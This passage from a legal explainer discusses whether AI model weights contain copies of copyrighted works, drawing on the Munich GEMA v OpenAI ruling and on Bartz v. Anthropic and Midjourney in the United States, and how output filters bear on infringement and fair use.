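If the model is itself a copy of a work, filtering its outputs doesn't remove that copy. Each new server that stores the weights could hold another copy, and releasing the weights would distribute the work to anyone who downloads them. The company might need a licence, an applicable exception, or a model that no longer contains the work. If the model could still generate the work, that would also be evidence that it contains a copy, even if users never saw the material. A pruned model might still count as a copy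 if a search like the one in *Finding Dori* could recover the images.

Filters would still be useful, because the Munich court found separate infringement in the outputs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists filters, licensing and retraining among the measures developers may need. But a filter that prevents new infringing outputs wouldn't resolve the court's objection to the copy in the model.

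In the United States, filters may also affect whether training is fair use. Midjourney cites *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a June 2025 ruling that training a language model on books was highly transformative, meaning it served a new purpose. But Anthropic had software to keep infringing text from reaching users, and the plaintiffs didn't allege that any had reached them. The judge said the case would have been different if the outputs had been infringing. Midjourney's position is weaker if, as the studios allege, it has no such filter for their characters.
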